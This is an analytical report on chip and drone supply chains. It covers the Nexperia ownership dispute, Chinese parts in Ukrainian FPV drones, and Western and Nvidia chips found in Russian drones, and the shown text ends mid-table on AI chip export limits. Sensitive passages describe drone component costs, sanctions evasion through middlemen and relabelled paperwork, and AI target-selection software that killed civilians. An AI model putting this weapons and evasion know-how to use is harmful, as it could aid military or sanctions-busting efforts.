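The Dutch government intervened a day after the American rule took effect. In a letter to parliament, the Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs (2025), Vincent Karremans, wrote that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, had been moving equipment, money and technology to a foreign company he controlled outside the group. According to the letter, there were also plans to close or greatly shrink the European factories and research sites. Zhang, who founded Wingtech, denies the allegations.

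Karremans used the 1952 Goods Availability Act. His order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business or staff for a year, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Hasn't Fully Regained Control of Nexperia Despite Dutch Gov't Lifting Order*. He insisted that he had not taken over the company and that normal production and exports could continue.

On 1 October, some of Nexperia's managers asked the Enterprise Chamber, the part of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that handles company disputes, to investigate Zhang. Within a week the court suspended him, appointed a director with a casting vote and placed all but one of Nexperia's shares under an administrator.

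On 4 October the Chinese government responded by requiring an export licence for deliveries from Nexperia's Chinese plants, and shipments to foreign customers stopped. Nexperia makes most of its wafers in Germany and Britain and ships them to plants in Asia for cutting, packaging and testing. The plant in Dongguan, in southern China, had handled about 70 per cent of shipments, according to its managers, cited in *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (Yicai Global, 2026).

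In late October Nexperia's Dutch head office stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. Nexperia says that its Chinese units had refused to pay for them, told customers to send money to unauthorised bank accounts and misused company seals. In China a document stamped with a company's seal generally binds the company, so the managers who held the seals could run the Chinese business whatever the head office told them. The Chinese units blame the head office for cutting off their supply.

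A finished chip needs both a wafer and a place in a packaging plant:

finished chips = wafers available or packaging capacity, whichever is smaller

Dongguan used to supply 70% of the parts Nexperia shipped. China's export block left foreign customers with only the 30% made elsewhere. When China began to allow exports again in November, Dongguan could ship the chips it had in stock and those it could make from its remaining wafers, but without new wafers it could not sustain its former supply for long.

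| Control over | Who used it | What it stopped | Way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | US government | Unlicensed American goods for Nexperia | Suspension of the rule |
| Ownership | Dutch government and court | Transfers out of Europe, Wingtech's votes | Chinese managers ignored the head office |
| Packaging | Chinese government | Exports from Dongguan | Exemptions, plants in Malaysia and the Philippines |
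| Wafers | Nexperia's Dutch management | Production in Dongguan | Wafers sold directly to customers, Chinese wafers |

The Dutch government denies that it acted under American pressure (DutchNews.nl, 2026). Court papers show that American officials told Dutch diplomats in June 2025 that Nexperia would almost certainly have to replace Zhang to win an exemption from the coming restrictions. This suggests that Washington wanted him replaced, but the Dutch also had their own reasons to act. The judges found signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy in anticipation of sanctions, without consulting colleagues, and had dropped agreements with the ministry, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*.

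### The effect on carmakers

Honda suffered the largest publicly reported loss. It stopped its factory in Celaya, Mexico, at the end of October, cut output in the United States and Canada, and paused plants in Japan and China around the New Year. In November it estimated that the shortage would mean about 110,000 fewer vehicles and 150 billion yen (nearly $1 billion) less operating profit, or about $9,000 per missing vehicle. Nissan planned to build about 900 fewer cars in one week at its plant in Kyushu. The German parts maker Bosch shortened working hours at some factories, and Mercedes-Benz looked for other suppliers.

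The worst of the shortage lasted about two months. The United States and China announced on 1 November that exports would resume, and Chinese officials began exempting individual buyers. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, less than a week after telling The Guardian that he would do it all again. A member of the Volt party told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that the party understood the need to intervene but found the execution messy.

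Supplies stayed tight for much longer. In July 2026 Stefan Tilger, Nexperia's interim chief executive, expected the main bottlenecks to last until the end of the year, according to IO+'s *Nexperia expects an end to chip shortages* (2026). That would be almost 15 months after the Chinese block.

### Two companies under one name

Nexperia is recovering without its Chinese units, with revenue rising from about $300 million in the first quarter of 2026 to $356 million in the second and $389 million in the third. The last figure is about three-quarters of its quarterly average in 2024, but the 2024 accounts still included the Chinese units' sales. By October, as it expanded in Malaysia and the Philippines, the company had installed capacity to package about 55 billion parts a year, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia grows revenue for another quarter without its Chinese units* (2026). If that is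 its total capacity there, it equals about half of what the whole company shipped each year before the dispute.

Nexperia is also looking for partners outside China. The Indian company Tata Electronics will package some of Nexperia's parts in Assam, and the two companies are preparing to make Nexperia's transistors at a wafer factory that Tata is still building in Gujarat. Polar Semiconductor, an American foundry, is another partner.

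In August 2026 Nexperia's Chinese side announced that it had rebuilt a domestic wafer supply after 330 days and could make transistors and logic chips entirely in China, as DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026) reported. This is the company's own claim, and foreign carmakers would still have to approve chips made from the new wafers. The 330 days would have begun at the end of September 2025, about four weeks before the head office stopped its wafer deliveries, so replacing the European wafers took closer to ten months.

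Karremans had argued that Europe was safer as long as the wafer plants and the packaging plant depended on each other. His intervention may have kept the wafer plants in Europe, but that dependence is disappearing.

### Who owns Nexperia

Wingtech still owns Nexperia's shares through a holding company, but the court-appointed administrator votes them. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered a full inquiry and kept these measures in place. Wingtech therefore cannot currently direct the company, but the affiliates rule depends on ownership. If the rule returns in January, Nexperia would probably come under it again unless BIS grants an exemption.

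The two sides are also suing each other, each in its own country. Wingtech sued in Dongguan in May for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and the return of its control of Nexperia. The court froze 2.1 billion yuan of assets and Nexperia's stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries. Nexperia said the freeze did not affect its operations because it had already lost control of those subsidiaries. In November Nexperia sued Wingtech and Zhang in the Netherlands for damages, which Wingtech puts at $2 billion.

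On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia and to withdraw certain claims in China. Wingtech faces penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys, according to Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026). Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026) reported that the company plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China. In practice, the Dutch court controls the votes, Wingtech's side controls the Dongguan plant, and neither can legally take what the other holds.

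The split has badly hurt the finances of both Nexperia and Wingtech. Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion of one-off losses for 2025, mostly from write-downs and the loss of its Chinese units. Wingtech's revenue fell by 93 per cent in the first nine months of 2026.

### Reducing the dependence

Infineon, STMicroelectronics and Bosch also make mature chips in Europe, so Karremans exaggerated when he called Nexperia the last company able to make such simple chips there. But the research firm TrendForce estimated that China's share of the world's foundry capacity for mature chips would rise from 31 per cent in 2023 to 39 per cent by 2027. Those figures cover chips of the 28-nanometre generation and older, and they exclude packaging, the step that Beijing blocked in Nexperia's case.

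The United States has charged a 50 per cent tariff on Chinese chips since January 2025. In December 2025 it found that China was using unfair methods to dominate the industry, but set a further tariff at zero until June 2027. From December 2027 American law will bar federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, CXMT or YMTC. The chip tariff applies to chips imported on their own, but many arrive inside finished products.

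The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 set a target of producing 20 per cent of the world's chips by 2030, but the EU's auditors expect it to fall far short. Germany is paying about half the cost of a €10 billion foundry in Dresden, which TSMC is building with Bosch, Infineon and NXP. The foundry will mainly make processors and controllers for cars and industry, rather than the single transistors and diodes that ran short in 2025. New wafer plants also do little to secure supply if their wafers still go to China for packaging.

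These parts are much cheaper to stockpile than most others. If a car contains 500 of them at two cents each, six months' supply for a company that builds a million cars a year costs about $5 million, a small fraction of what Honda expected to lose. Automotive-grade parts cost more than the average part, but the total would still be small. Knowing what to store is harder, because carmakers buy finished circuit boards and often do not know who made the transistors on them. In a US Commerce Department survey published in December 2024, almost half the companies could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese foundries.

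## Parts for Ukraine's drones

Ukraine uses millions of rare-earth magnets and cheap transistors in first-person-view (FPV) drones. An FPV drone is a small, cheap aircraft that a pilot steers using video from its camera. Most of those in Ukraine carry explosives and fly only once, so factories must constantly build replacements. Chinese companies make many of the parts and also sell them to Russia.

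### What is in a small drone

The flight controller is a circuit board with a small processor and motion sensors. It compares the drone's movement with the pilot's commands and sets the speed of each motor. If a gust pushes one corner down, the motor at that corner speeds up. The motor controllers, usually four on one board, supply current to the motors. One radio receives the pilot's commands and another sends back video. Some drones instead trail a glass fibre many kilometres long, which carries both signals and is immune to Russian jammers.

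The table is a rough, priced list of parts for a drone with four motors. The controller price comes from *Drones* (Tollast, 2025), a study for RUSI, a British defence think tank. The battery and thermal-camera prices come from *Building the Arsenal*, which the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian military research group, wrote with a defence trade association. The other prices are approximate retail prices for hobby parts.

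| Part | What it does | Approximate price | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | Holds everything together | $20–40 | Ukraine, often from imported carbon fibre; China |
| Four motors | Turn the propellers | $60–120 | China (T-Motor and others); Ukraine (Motor-G) |
| Flight controller and motor controllers | Steady the drone and drive the motors | $70 for a Chinese set | China (SpeedyBee); Ukraine (Vyriy and others), with imported chips |
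| Day camera | Shows the pilot the way | $15–30 | China (Caddx, Foxeer) |
| Radios and antennas | Carry commands and pictures | $40–80 | China; Ukraine, with imported chips |
| Battery pack | Supplies the current | $90–130 | Ukraine, with cells from China, South Korea and Taiwan |
| Thermal camera, for night flights | Shows warm objects in the dark | $400–500 for a high-end module, later over $1,500 (US market) | China; Ukraine, with imported sensors and lenses |

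Without a thermal camera, the parts cost about $300 to $470. Tollast gives a similar figure of less than $500 for some FPV drones, but warns that such prices often leave out labour, the pilot's equipment and the explosives. At the later American price, a high-end thermal module costs at least three times as much as all the other parts together, though many FPV drones use simpler modules.

Parts from outside China cost more. Tollast found a flight controller that meets American rules against Chinese parts for just over $90, and the matching motor controller for another $90. Together they cost more than two and a half times as much as the $70 Chinese set.

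The Snake Island Institute puts the average price of a transistor suitable for drone motors at $0.25 from a Chinese supplier and $1.25 from Infineon or Texas Instruments. A drone with four motors needs 24 of them, so using the Western ones would add $24 to the cost of each drone, or $96 million for 4 million drones. The real gap is probably smaller, because the Chinese price is for bulk orders and the Western price is for retail sales.

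One chip, the AT7456E, has no direct substitute. It displays the battery level, speed and altitude over the pilot's video, and only Chinese factories produce it. Western and Japanese companies don't make a specialised chip for this job because the market is small. Engineers can use a general-purpose video processor instead, but it costs much more and is harder to fit into the design.

### From whole drones to parts

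Ukraine made an estimated 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022 and imported about 530,000, of which 97 per cent came from China. Many were Mavics, folding camera drones from the Chinese company DJI, the world's largest drone maker. DJI suspended direct sales to Ukraine and Russia in April 2022, so Ukrainian units and volunteers turned to resellers. The price of a Mavic 3 rose from about $2,600 to $2,900 by mid-year.

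In 2023 the Ukrainian parliament removed value-added tax and customs duty from imported drones and finished parts. For much of that year army units could also buy drones with income tax collected in the cities where the units were registered. The Snake Island Institute counts 7 Ukrainian drone makers in 2022, 87 in 2023 and more than 500 in 2024. Most of them assembled drones from Chinese parts in Ukraine, where they could change a design within days if soldiers found a problem.

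Ukraine produced more than 2.2 million drones in 2024, according to RUSI's *Drones Win Battles, Components Win Wars*. In ChinaTalk's *How Ukraine Scaled to Millions of Drones* (2026), Catarina Buchatskiy said that by 2026 Ukrainian companies did the final assembly of 99 per cent of the country's drones and could make up to 5 million FPV drones a year. Actual output also depends on money and parts.

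### China's controls on drones and parts

China's first controls, in 2023, covered long-range drones and equipment including certain engines, infrared cameras, radios and lasers. In September 2024 it added restrictions on flight controllers, frames, motors, radio modules and ordinary cameras. The new restrictions disrupted Ukrainian workshops more than the first controls because they limited shipments of motors, cameras and radio parts by parcel post.

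In a 2025 survey by the Snake Island Institute, 29 of 30 Ukrainian manufacturers still imported parts from China, although the institute writes that the 2024 controls effectively cut them off. Twelve reported delays in deliveries from China, and seven had trouble with customs or shipping restrictions. One manufacturer said that Chinese deliveries to his company were hardly late, but that other Ukrainian firms had to wait behind large Russian orders.

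Estimates of the effect on prices vary widely. By February 2024 some parts for flight controllers had tripled in price, and in mid-2025 Chinese suppliers were asking at least double for many items. But Oleksii Babenko, who founded the Ukrainian drone maker Vyriy, said buying through a third country added only 1 to 2 per cent to the price and that delay was the bigger problem. Both accounts may be right, since a middleman's fee can be small even when the part is scarce and expensive.

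The middlemen work in countries such as Poland, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates. In AP's *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine's drone arsenal?*, one Ukrainian executive said his company's partners move goods through two other countries before sending them to Ukraine. Another said companies sometimes change the product descriptions on official paperwork.

Chinese officials have tried to close these routes. Bloomberg reported in December 2024 that Chinese companies were cutting sales of drone parts to the United States and Europe, which also threatened deliveries to Ukraine, according to Kyiv Post's *US-China Trade Fight Hits Drones, Impacting Ukraine*. In October 2025 Yuriy Lomykovskyi, a co-founder of Iron, a network of Ukrainian defence companies, said that China was blocking parts bound for Poland and the Baltic states because it knew where they would end up (24 Kanal, *Китай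 целенаправленно "перекрывает кислород" украинскому производству дронов*). A year later the routes were still open, though slow and expensive.

China's latest revision of its drone export controls took effect on 18 November 2026. It relaxes controls on some complete drones and tightens them on certain key parts, according to Global Times' *How China's drone export control adjustments help balance development and security* (2026). Exporters now need licences for jet engines above a certain thrust, powerful radios, and some electric motors and motor controllers. HK01's *中國商務部優化無人機出口管制* (2026), a Hong Kong news report, gives thresholds of 48 volts and 3 kilowatts for some parts.

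A typical FPV motor runs on a battery of about 25 volts, so the new rule seems not to cover it. The large drones that drop bombs or carry supplies are more likely to need the controlled motors. Ordinary motors may still be delayed at the border. Exporters have to declare when a product comes close to the limits, and customs officers will hold a shipment while they check a doubtful declaration, according to ET Net's *三部門：優化調整無人機出口管制措施* (2026).

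### What the customs figures leave out

China supplied 88.9 per cent of Ukraine's imported drone parts by value in the first five months of 2024. Its share fell to about 38 per cent in the first half of 2025 and to 28 per cent in the first eight months of 2026, according to Ukrainian customs data cited by the Snake Island Institute and AP. Taken at face value, these figures would mean that Ukraine had replaced more than two-thirds of its Chinese supply in under three years.

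However, the figures count only goods that arrive directly from China. AP reports that many parts recorded as Polish or Czech were very likely made in China. The true Chinese share is therefore:

direct share + (share from elsewhere × fraction of it made in China)

If half of the parts imported from other countries were really Chinese, China's share in 2026 would be 64 per cent (28 + 72 × 0.5), but nobody has measured that fraction. Lomykovskyi estimated in October 2025 that about 60 per cent of components still came from China. If his estimate covers the same goods as the customs figures for the first half of 2025, a little over a third of the parts imported from other countries were Chinese.

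The customs data may also miss many parts. Ukraine recorded $135 million of imported drone parts in 2024, or about $60 for each of the 2.2 million drones it made. The parts in the table cost at least five times as much per drone, and Ukraine made few of them that year. Much of the rest probably came in under other customs headings, such as those for batteries and electric motors. If the 2026 data use the same headings, the 28 per cent figure covers only some of a drone's parts.

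Surveys of manufacturers show much greater dependence on China, although they record only whether a company buys any Chinese parts, not how many. The Kyiv Independent's *'Little by little away from China'* reports that in 2025 only 5 per cent of the members of the Ukrainian Council of Defence Industry said they used no Chinese parts. The council is the trade association behind the institute's survey, in which 23 of the 30 companies wanted to stop using Chinese parts.

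Ukraine has still made real progress, which partly explains the fall in direct imports. But some of the fall is due to parts arriving by longer routes, which China's own controls encouraged.

### What Ukraine can and cannot make

Frames were the easiest part to replace. More than 85 per cent of the companies in the institute's survey make their own or buy them in Ukraine, often from firms that used to make ordinary plastic or aluminium goods. The carbon fibre in Ukrainian frames is usually imported, and some of the frames cost more than Chinese ones.

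The electronics in Ukraine's drones are only partly Ukrainian. Vyriy's flight controller has a European processor, a motion sensor from a Japanese company and a Chinese chip for the display. Ukrainian workers solder the components onto the board, but Chinese factories make most of the bare boards. Making even a simple transistor would take a chip factory, and Ukraine has none that could supply the drone industry.

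Three years ago Vyriy relied on China for nearly 90 per cent of the components in its attack drones. Babenko now says that 70 to 80 per cent are made in Ukraine. That figure probably includes parts for which a Ukrainian company did only the last stage of the work. In 2024 Vyriy set out to build drones entirely from local parts, but it still needed Chinese magnets and some Chinese electronics.

Motor-G, Ukraine's largest maker of drone motors, shows how long this kind of substitution takes. Its founders ran an industrial ventilation business and thought a motor would be simple to copy. They needed seven months to build a prototype and about a year and a half to start mass production, in December 2024. By August 2025 the factory was close to making 100,000 motors a month, enough for 25,000 four-motor drones, or about 6 per cent of the 400,000 drones a month the government wanted.

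The company imports its magnets and some of its testing equipment from China, and its copper wire comes from abroad. It pays value-added tax and duty on these materials, while finished Chinese motors enter Ukraine free of both. The exemption, which parliament introduced to get drones to the army quickly, now gives Chinese motors a price advantage over Ukrainian ones.

Drone batteries are also only partly Ukrainian. A battery pack consists of several cells, which store the energy, wired together with a protective circuit. FPV drones need cells that can release their energy within minutes without overheating. Ukrainian workshops began assembling packs in 2023, which let them choose better cells and adapt each pack to a particular drone. But Ukraine lacks the materials and chemical plants to make the cells, so it imports them. Its imports of lithium-ion cells and packs, for drones and many other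 products, rose from 6.1 million in 2021 to 55.9 million in 2024.

Chinese companies dominate the market for small, fast-discharging battery cells, but buyers have other options. Ukrainian companies such as Wild Hornets and Accum Systems make battery packs with cells from South Korea's Samsung and Taiwan's Molicel, and these packs cost about the same as foreign ones. A Chinese export ban would cause shortages while everyone turned to the same few suppliers, but Ukraine would still have a source of cells.

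### The thermal sensor shortage

Thermal cameras are much harder to replace. Their sensors have thousands of pixels that warm slightly when infrared radiation from an engine or a person reaches them. The warmth changes each pixel's electrical resistance, and the camera turns these changes into a picture. Ordinary glass blocks this radiation, so the lenses usually contain germanium, a metal whose export China controls.

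At least four Ukrainian companies design and assemble thermal cameras for drones. The most common Ukrainian models have 256 by 192 pixels and cost about the same as similar Chinese ones, or less in large orders. A 640 by 512 camera has almost seven times as many pixels and shows smaller or more distant objects. None of the companies can make its own sensors or lenses. By one estimate in the institute's report, about 90 per cent of the thermal cameras sold in Ukraine are Chinese.

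Andrii Taganskyi, an executive at the camera maker Odd Systems, told AP that Ukraine could build thermal cameras entirely from European parts, but not nearly enough of them. Europe makes about 600,000 thermal sensors a year, 15 per cent of the 4 million he estimates Ukraine needs. European and American customers already take most of what their own factories make.

Taganskyi's estimate of Ukraine's need is probably high. It is close to the number of FPV drones Ukraine can build in a year, which would mean putting a thermal camera on almost every one, and his company sells such cameras. But even half his estimate would be more than three times European production. A Chinese ban on sensors would therefore hurt Ukraine's night flights first, while many daytime drones could keep flying.

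Oleksandr Yakovenko, founder of the large Ukrainian drone maker TAF, estimates that switching entirely to Western parts could raise costs by up to 60 per cent and cut output by a similar amount. Higher costs alone would cut output by less, since a budget that buys 100,000 drones at $400 each buys 62,500 at $640, a fall of 37.5 per cent. A fall of 60 per cent would also require a shortage of parts, which the sensor figures make plausible. Yakovenko knows the market well, but his company benefits from cheap Chinese parts, and no independent study appears to have checked his estimate.

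### Russian orders at the same factories

Russia depends on China for drone parts even more than Ukraine does, according to experts cited by AP, partly because Western sanctions limit its other sources. Chinese companies reportedly exported at least $67 million of parts and materials to sanctioned Russian drone producers in 2023 and 2024. The goods came from 97 suppliers and included engines, chips, lenses and carbon fibre.

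Tollast reports that China's direct drone shipments to Russia in the first half of 2024 were worth $14.5 million, 72 times as much as its direct sales to Ukraine. The ratio shows that Russia could order more openly than Ukraine, but it exaggerates the difference in supply because Ukraine was getting most of its Chinese drones through resellers in other countries. The figures also do not include parts.

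Russian buyers have also bought factories. Yakovenko was negotiating for the entire output of a Chinese plant that made about 100,000 motors a month when a Russian buyer bought the plant. A Chinese supplier told Babenko that he could suddenly order motors with almost no wait, because its main Russian customer had bought production lines and moved at least one factory's equipment to Russia. Such purchases can cause a shortage for Ukraine at first and then free up capacity. Both accounts come from Ukrainian competitors, so they show that such deals happen but not how common they are.

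Sharing suppliers can also give away military secrets. Ukrainian soldiers recovered a Russian drone with advanced antennas, and Babenko's company, Vyriy, traced them to a Chinese manufacturer. The manufacturer, which had developed the antennas for Russia, first refused to sell Vyriy several hundred, then agreed on condition that Vyriy keep the deal private. A Russian buyer could presumably learn about Ukrainian equipment in the same way.

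The November 2026 rules also restrict the kind of jet engine that powers the newest Gerans, Russia's long-range attack drones. Ukraine's prime minister said Russia could launch up to 6,500 jet-powered drones in November, compared with 530 in August. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, welcomed the rules but said they left out navigation modules, anti-jamming antennas, stabilised cameras and the small motors that move a drone's control surfaces, according to the Kyiv Independent's *China tightens export controls on components for Russian drones*. The rules' effect will depend on how many licences Chinese officials give to Russian buyers.

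Beijing says it treats both sides alike. Its foreign ministry told AP that China takes a "prudent and responsible" approach to military exports, opposes the military use of civilian drones and wants a political settlement of the war. The commerce ministry says that the new controls protect national security and help prevent the spread of weapons, and that it will approve applications that meet the rules, according to Global Times' *China updates UAV export controls covering 3-hour endurance*.

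Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, describes China as "slightly on Russia's side". He says it is more open to Russian buyers but does not supply weapons directly. The trade in parts broadly fits his description. Chinese factories still sell to both armies, but Russian companies have been able to buy entire production lines in China, while Ukrainian companies often have to order motors through two other countries.

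## Western chips in Russian drones

Western governments have restricted electronics exports to Russia since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but Russian factories still build attack drones with American and European chips, some only months old. In 2022 the British think tank RUSI examined 450 components from more than 27 kinds of Russian military equipment. American companies had made about 70 per cent of the components, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Majority of components in weapons used by Russian army in Ukraine*. The American share of components in Russia's newest jet drones is often just as high.

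### The high-priority list and the chip trade

In 2023 the United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan began publishing a joint list of the goods that Russian weapons makers need most. By 2024 this Common High Priority List covered 50 customs codes, with integrated circuits in the top tier. Exporters, banks and customs officers use it to decide which sales to check more closely, such as a large order from a new trading company in Hong Kong.

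Customs codes are broad. The one for processors and controllers covers chips for both washing machines and servers, so an officer learns little from it about what the buyer wants. The trade in small chips is also hard to follow. Chipmakers sell directly to large customers and through distributors to smaller ones. A factory with surplus chips sells them to a broker, who may sell them to another trader. Small chips usually have no individual serial numbers. They come on reels of several thousand, and their markings show at most the production date and batch, though one batch can go to many buyers.

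Russia needs very few chips by the industry's standards. Freedom Bunker's *US Firms Account For 75% Of Chips Powering Russia’s New Jet Drone* (2026) summarises a study by the Ukrainian defence news site Militarnyi of the Geran-4, a jet-powered attack drone. Texas Instruments and a company it bought in 2011 made 61 of the parts in the drone's onboard computer. If Russia built 3,000 drones a month, it would need about 2.2 million of these parts a year. Texas Instruments makes tens of billions of chips a year, so this would be around a hundredth of 1 per cent of its output.

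Ukraine estimates that Russia imported 2.2 million electronic components suitable for weapons in 2025, according to *Odkritje v novem ruskem orožju je velika težava za Ukrajino* (2026), a Slovenian news report. The Geran-4 alone would use that many components from one American company, and Russia builds many other weapons. The estimate is therefore probably much too low, or it covers only some kinds of component.

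Traders in China and Hong Kong, and less often in the United Arab Emirates and Kyrgyzstan, buy Western chips in places such as Malaysia, Taiwan and the Philippines and sell them on to Russia. Aktuálně.cz's *V troskách ruských dronů Ukrajinci našli nové západní čipy* (2026) reports that Kyiv Independent journalists found this pattern in customs records. The journalists had earlier managed to buy American chips by posing as a Russian weapons maker. One Moscow supplier, Niokr-Trade, advertises an "unlimited" range of imported components. The German chipmaker Infineon says it closed its Russian subsidiary after the invasion but finds it extremely difficult to control sales throughout a product's life.

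### What investigators found in the wreckage

Ukrainian investigators have identified more than 16,000 foreign components in Russian weapons since the full-scale invasion, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026). Most published studies cover only one drone. *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026) gives component counts for a Geran-4 and a Geran-5, which resembles a small cruise missile. UA.News' *Most of the foreign components of the new Russian Gerani-5* (2026) covers a shorter version of the Geran-5 that landed almost intact in a field.

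| What investigators examined | Foreign parts identified | American | Chinese | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geran-4, shot down in August 2026 | At least 98 | 76 | 10 | Shumlianskyi |
| Geran-5, brought down in September 2026 | 115 | 81 | 11 | Shumlianskyi |
| Shorter Geran-5, autumn 2026 | 93 | 52 | 10 | UA.News |
| Onboard computer of a Geran-4, reported in October 2026 | 105 | At least 80 | Not given | Freedom Bunker |

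Date codes show that Russia is getting newly made parts, not just using up old stocks. In a Geran-4 shot down in August, probably the one in the table, 12 parts had readable dates. Seven were from 2026, three from 2025 and two from 2024. A diode branded Vishay, an American company, was made in the seventh week of 2026 (code 2607) and was in a drone over Ukraine about six months later. A microcontroller branded STMicroelectronics, a European company, was made in early February and had been assembled and tested in Malaysia.

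The older Geran-2, a slow propeller drone, contains far more Chinese electronics. Shumlianskyi writes that the Chinese share of its foreign electronics had reached 65 per cent by May 2026. That date appears to be a year late. Romanenko (2025), in *Share of Chinese electronics in Shahed drones grows to 65%*, reported in July 2025 that Ukrainian military intelligence had found a share of 60 to 65 per cent in a Geran-2 from May 2025. *Chinese electronics now predominant in Russian "Geran-2" drones*, from the same month, gives the same date. Both relied on the same statement, but neither could have been describing a drone from 2026. The trend has continued since then, according to a Ukrainian weapons researcher quoted in Interfax-Ukraine's *Around 50 parts in each Shahed manufactured in China and Taiwan* (2026). (Shahed is the Iranian name for these drones.)

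The results depend heavily on which parts investigators can identify. In Ukrainian intelligence's first Geran-4 study, published in May 2026, most of the identified parts were Chinese, including the engine and much of the antenna, according to Militarnyi's *Defence Intelligence of Ukraine Finds Extensive Western Components in Russian Geran-4 Drone*. By August, the American share of the parts identified in another Geran-4 was 78 per cent. The later investigators had more of the small chips to examine, and Russia probably hadn't replaced most of the electronics in three months.

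Militarnyi's October count assigns each part to the country where the manufacturer's parent company is registered, so an "American" chip may never have been in the United States. A count of small parts can also hide who made the larger assemblies. Chinese factories build the flight computers of the Geran-4 and Geran-5 to order for Alabuga, the Russian industrial zone where workers assemble the drones. Chips from Western companies on those boards count as Western, although Russia buys the finished computer from China. The chipmaker's last traceable customer may then be a Chinese electronics factory with plenty of civilian business.

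The counts do not show which parts would be hard to replace, because a two-cent diode and the main processor each count as one. The October list includes a Texas Instruments chip for a serial data line, but the Geran-4 in the May study had a Chinese chip that does a similar job, so Russia could probably do without the American one. Replacing the Texas Instruments processor that controls onboard systems would be harder, because engineers would have to adapt the control software and repeat test flights. The total of 76 American parts may mean that Russia depends on American chips, or only that its suppliers can still get them easily. The change in the Geran-2 suggests that Russia can replace many of the American parts when it has to.

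### Computers that find the target

A drone needs much more computing power to attack without a pilot than to fly to fixed coordinates. Its camera takes perhaps 30 pictures a second. For each one, a neural network multiplies the pixel values by stored numbers, adds up the results and repeats this through many layers. The output is a list of objects, such as "fuel tank", and their positions in the picture. A simpler program then follows the chosen object from one picture to the next, and the flight controller steers towards it.

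A small network of this kind might need 30 billion operations for each picture, or 0.9 trillion a second at 30 pictures a second. Processing also has to be quick, because a drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in a tenth of a second and would otherwise be steering by an old picture. Sending the video to a data centre would add delay and need a radio link, which the enemy can jam.

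Nvidia's Jetson modules suit this job because each combines a processor and memory on a board about the size of a bank card. Investigators have found them in several Russian weapons:

- The Lancet-3, a small attack drone, used a Jetson to find and follow objects, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*.
- The V2U flies without satellite navigation and has a Jetson Orin inside a minicomputer from the Chinese company Leetop, according to Focus' *У новітніх російських дронах V2U зі ШІ знайшли американські чипи*, a Ukrainian report.
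- A Shahed variant, probably built in Iran, used a Jetson Orin for AI tasks and video, according to UNN's *Russia is modernizing Geran-2 drones using foreign components*.
- The S-71M cruise missile contained what appears to be a Jetson Orin NX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims*. That report dates the chip's packaging to March 2025, while HotHardware's *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* gives October 2025.

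Russian forces also put Jetson Orins in Molniyas, cheap fixed-wing drones, during tests near Zaporizhzhia between May and July 2026. On 6 July one of these drones killed three civilians. Operators had sent it towards a petrol station, and software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks chose the final aim point. The drone hit an apartment building on the way and exploded near people sheltering below. Investigators could read the software because the modules had no encryption, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which summarises a New York Times investigation. Mint's *Is Russia using Nvidia minicomputers to power AI drones?* explains that in earlier AI-guided drones, a pilot usually had to confirm the target.

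Ukraine uses similar technology. Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested a fully autonomous system against fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. Less is public about the computers in these drones than about those in Russian ones, because Ukraine publishes details of captured Russian equipment but keeps its own designs secret. One known supplier is Auterion, a Virginia drone software company that agreed in 2025 to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance computers under a Pentagon contract.

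Chinese computers can already do some of this work. The shorter Geran-5 compares pictures from its camera with stored images of the route, which lets it correct its course without satellite navigation. It does this on a Coke Pi, a Chinese counterpart of the Raspberry Pi, a cheap British hobby computer. The RK3588, a more powerful chip from the Chinese company Rockchip, can perform about 6 trillion 8-bit operations a second. That is more than six times what the small network in the example needs, although real programs reach only part of a chip's top speed. A larger network, or several cameras, would need a faster chip. Horizon Robotics, another Chinese company, rates one of its chips for cars at 128 trillion operations a second. Russian developers would have to convert their models and rewrite any software that relies on Nvidia's tools, but they wouldn't need an American processor.

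### Far below the limit for AI chips

The American limits on AI chips use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's data sheet (2026) gives two speeds for the 16-gigabyte Jetson Orin NX in its fastest mode: 157 trillion 8-bit "sparse" operations a second and 78 trillion "dense" ones. The sparse figure is twice as high because, as with the H100, it includes calculations the chip can skip. Qualcomm (2025), a competing chip designer, calls the dense figure the hardware's true performance.

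BIS uses the dense figure, added up over all the processing units on the chip, as the Federal Register text explains. The module's TPP is therefore:

78 × 8 = 624

In the module's slower standard mode it is 400. Using the sparse figure by mistake would give 1,256. The table applies the same method to other chips. The speed for the Orin Nano is half the sparse figure on Nvidia's product page, and the speed for the AGX Orin comes from Nvidia (2022).

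| Processor | Trillions of dense 8-bit operations a second | TPP | Share of the 4,800 limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockchip RK3588 | 6 | 48 | 1% |
| Jetson Orin Nano, 8 gigabytes | about 34 | about 270 | 6% |
| Jetson Orin NX, 16 gigabytes | 78 | 624 | 13% |
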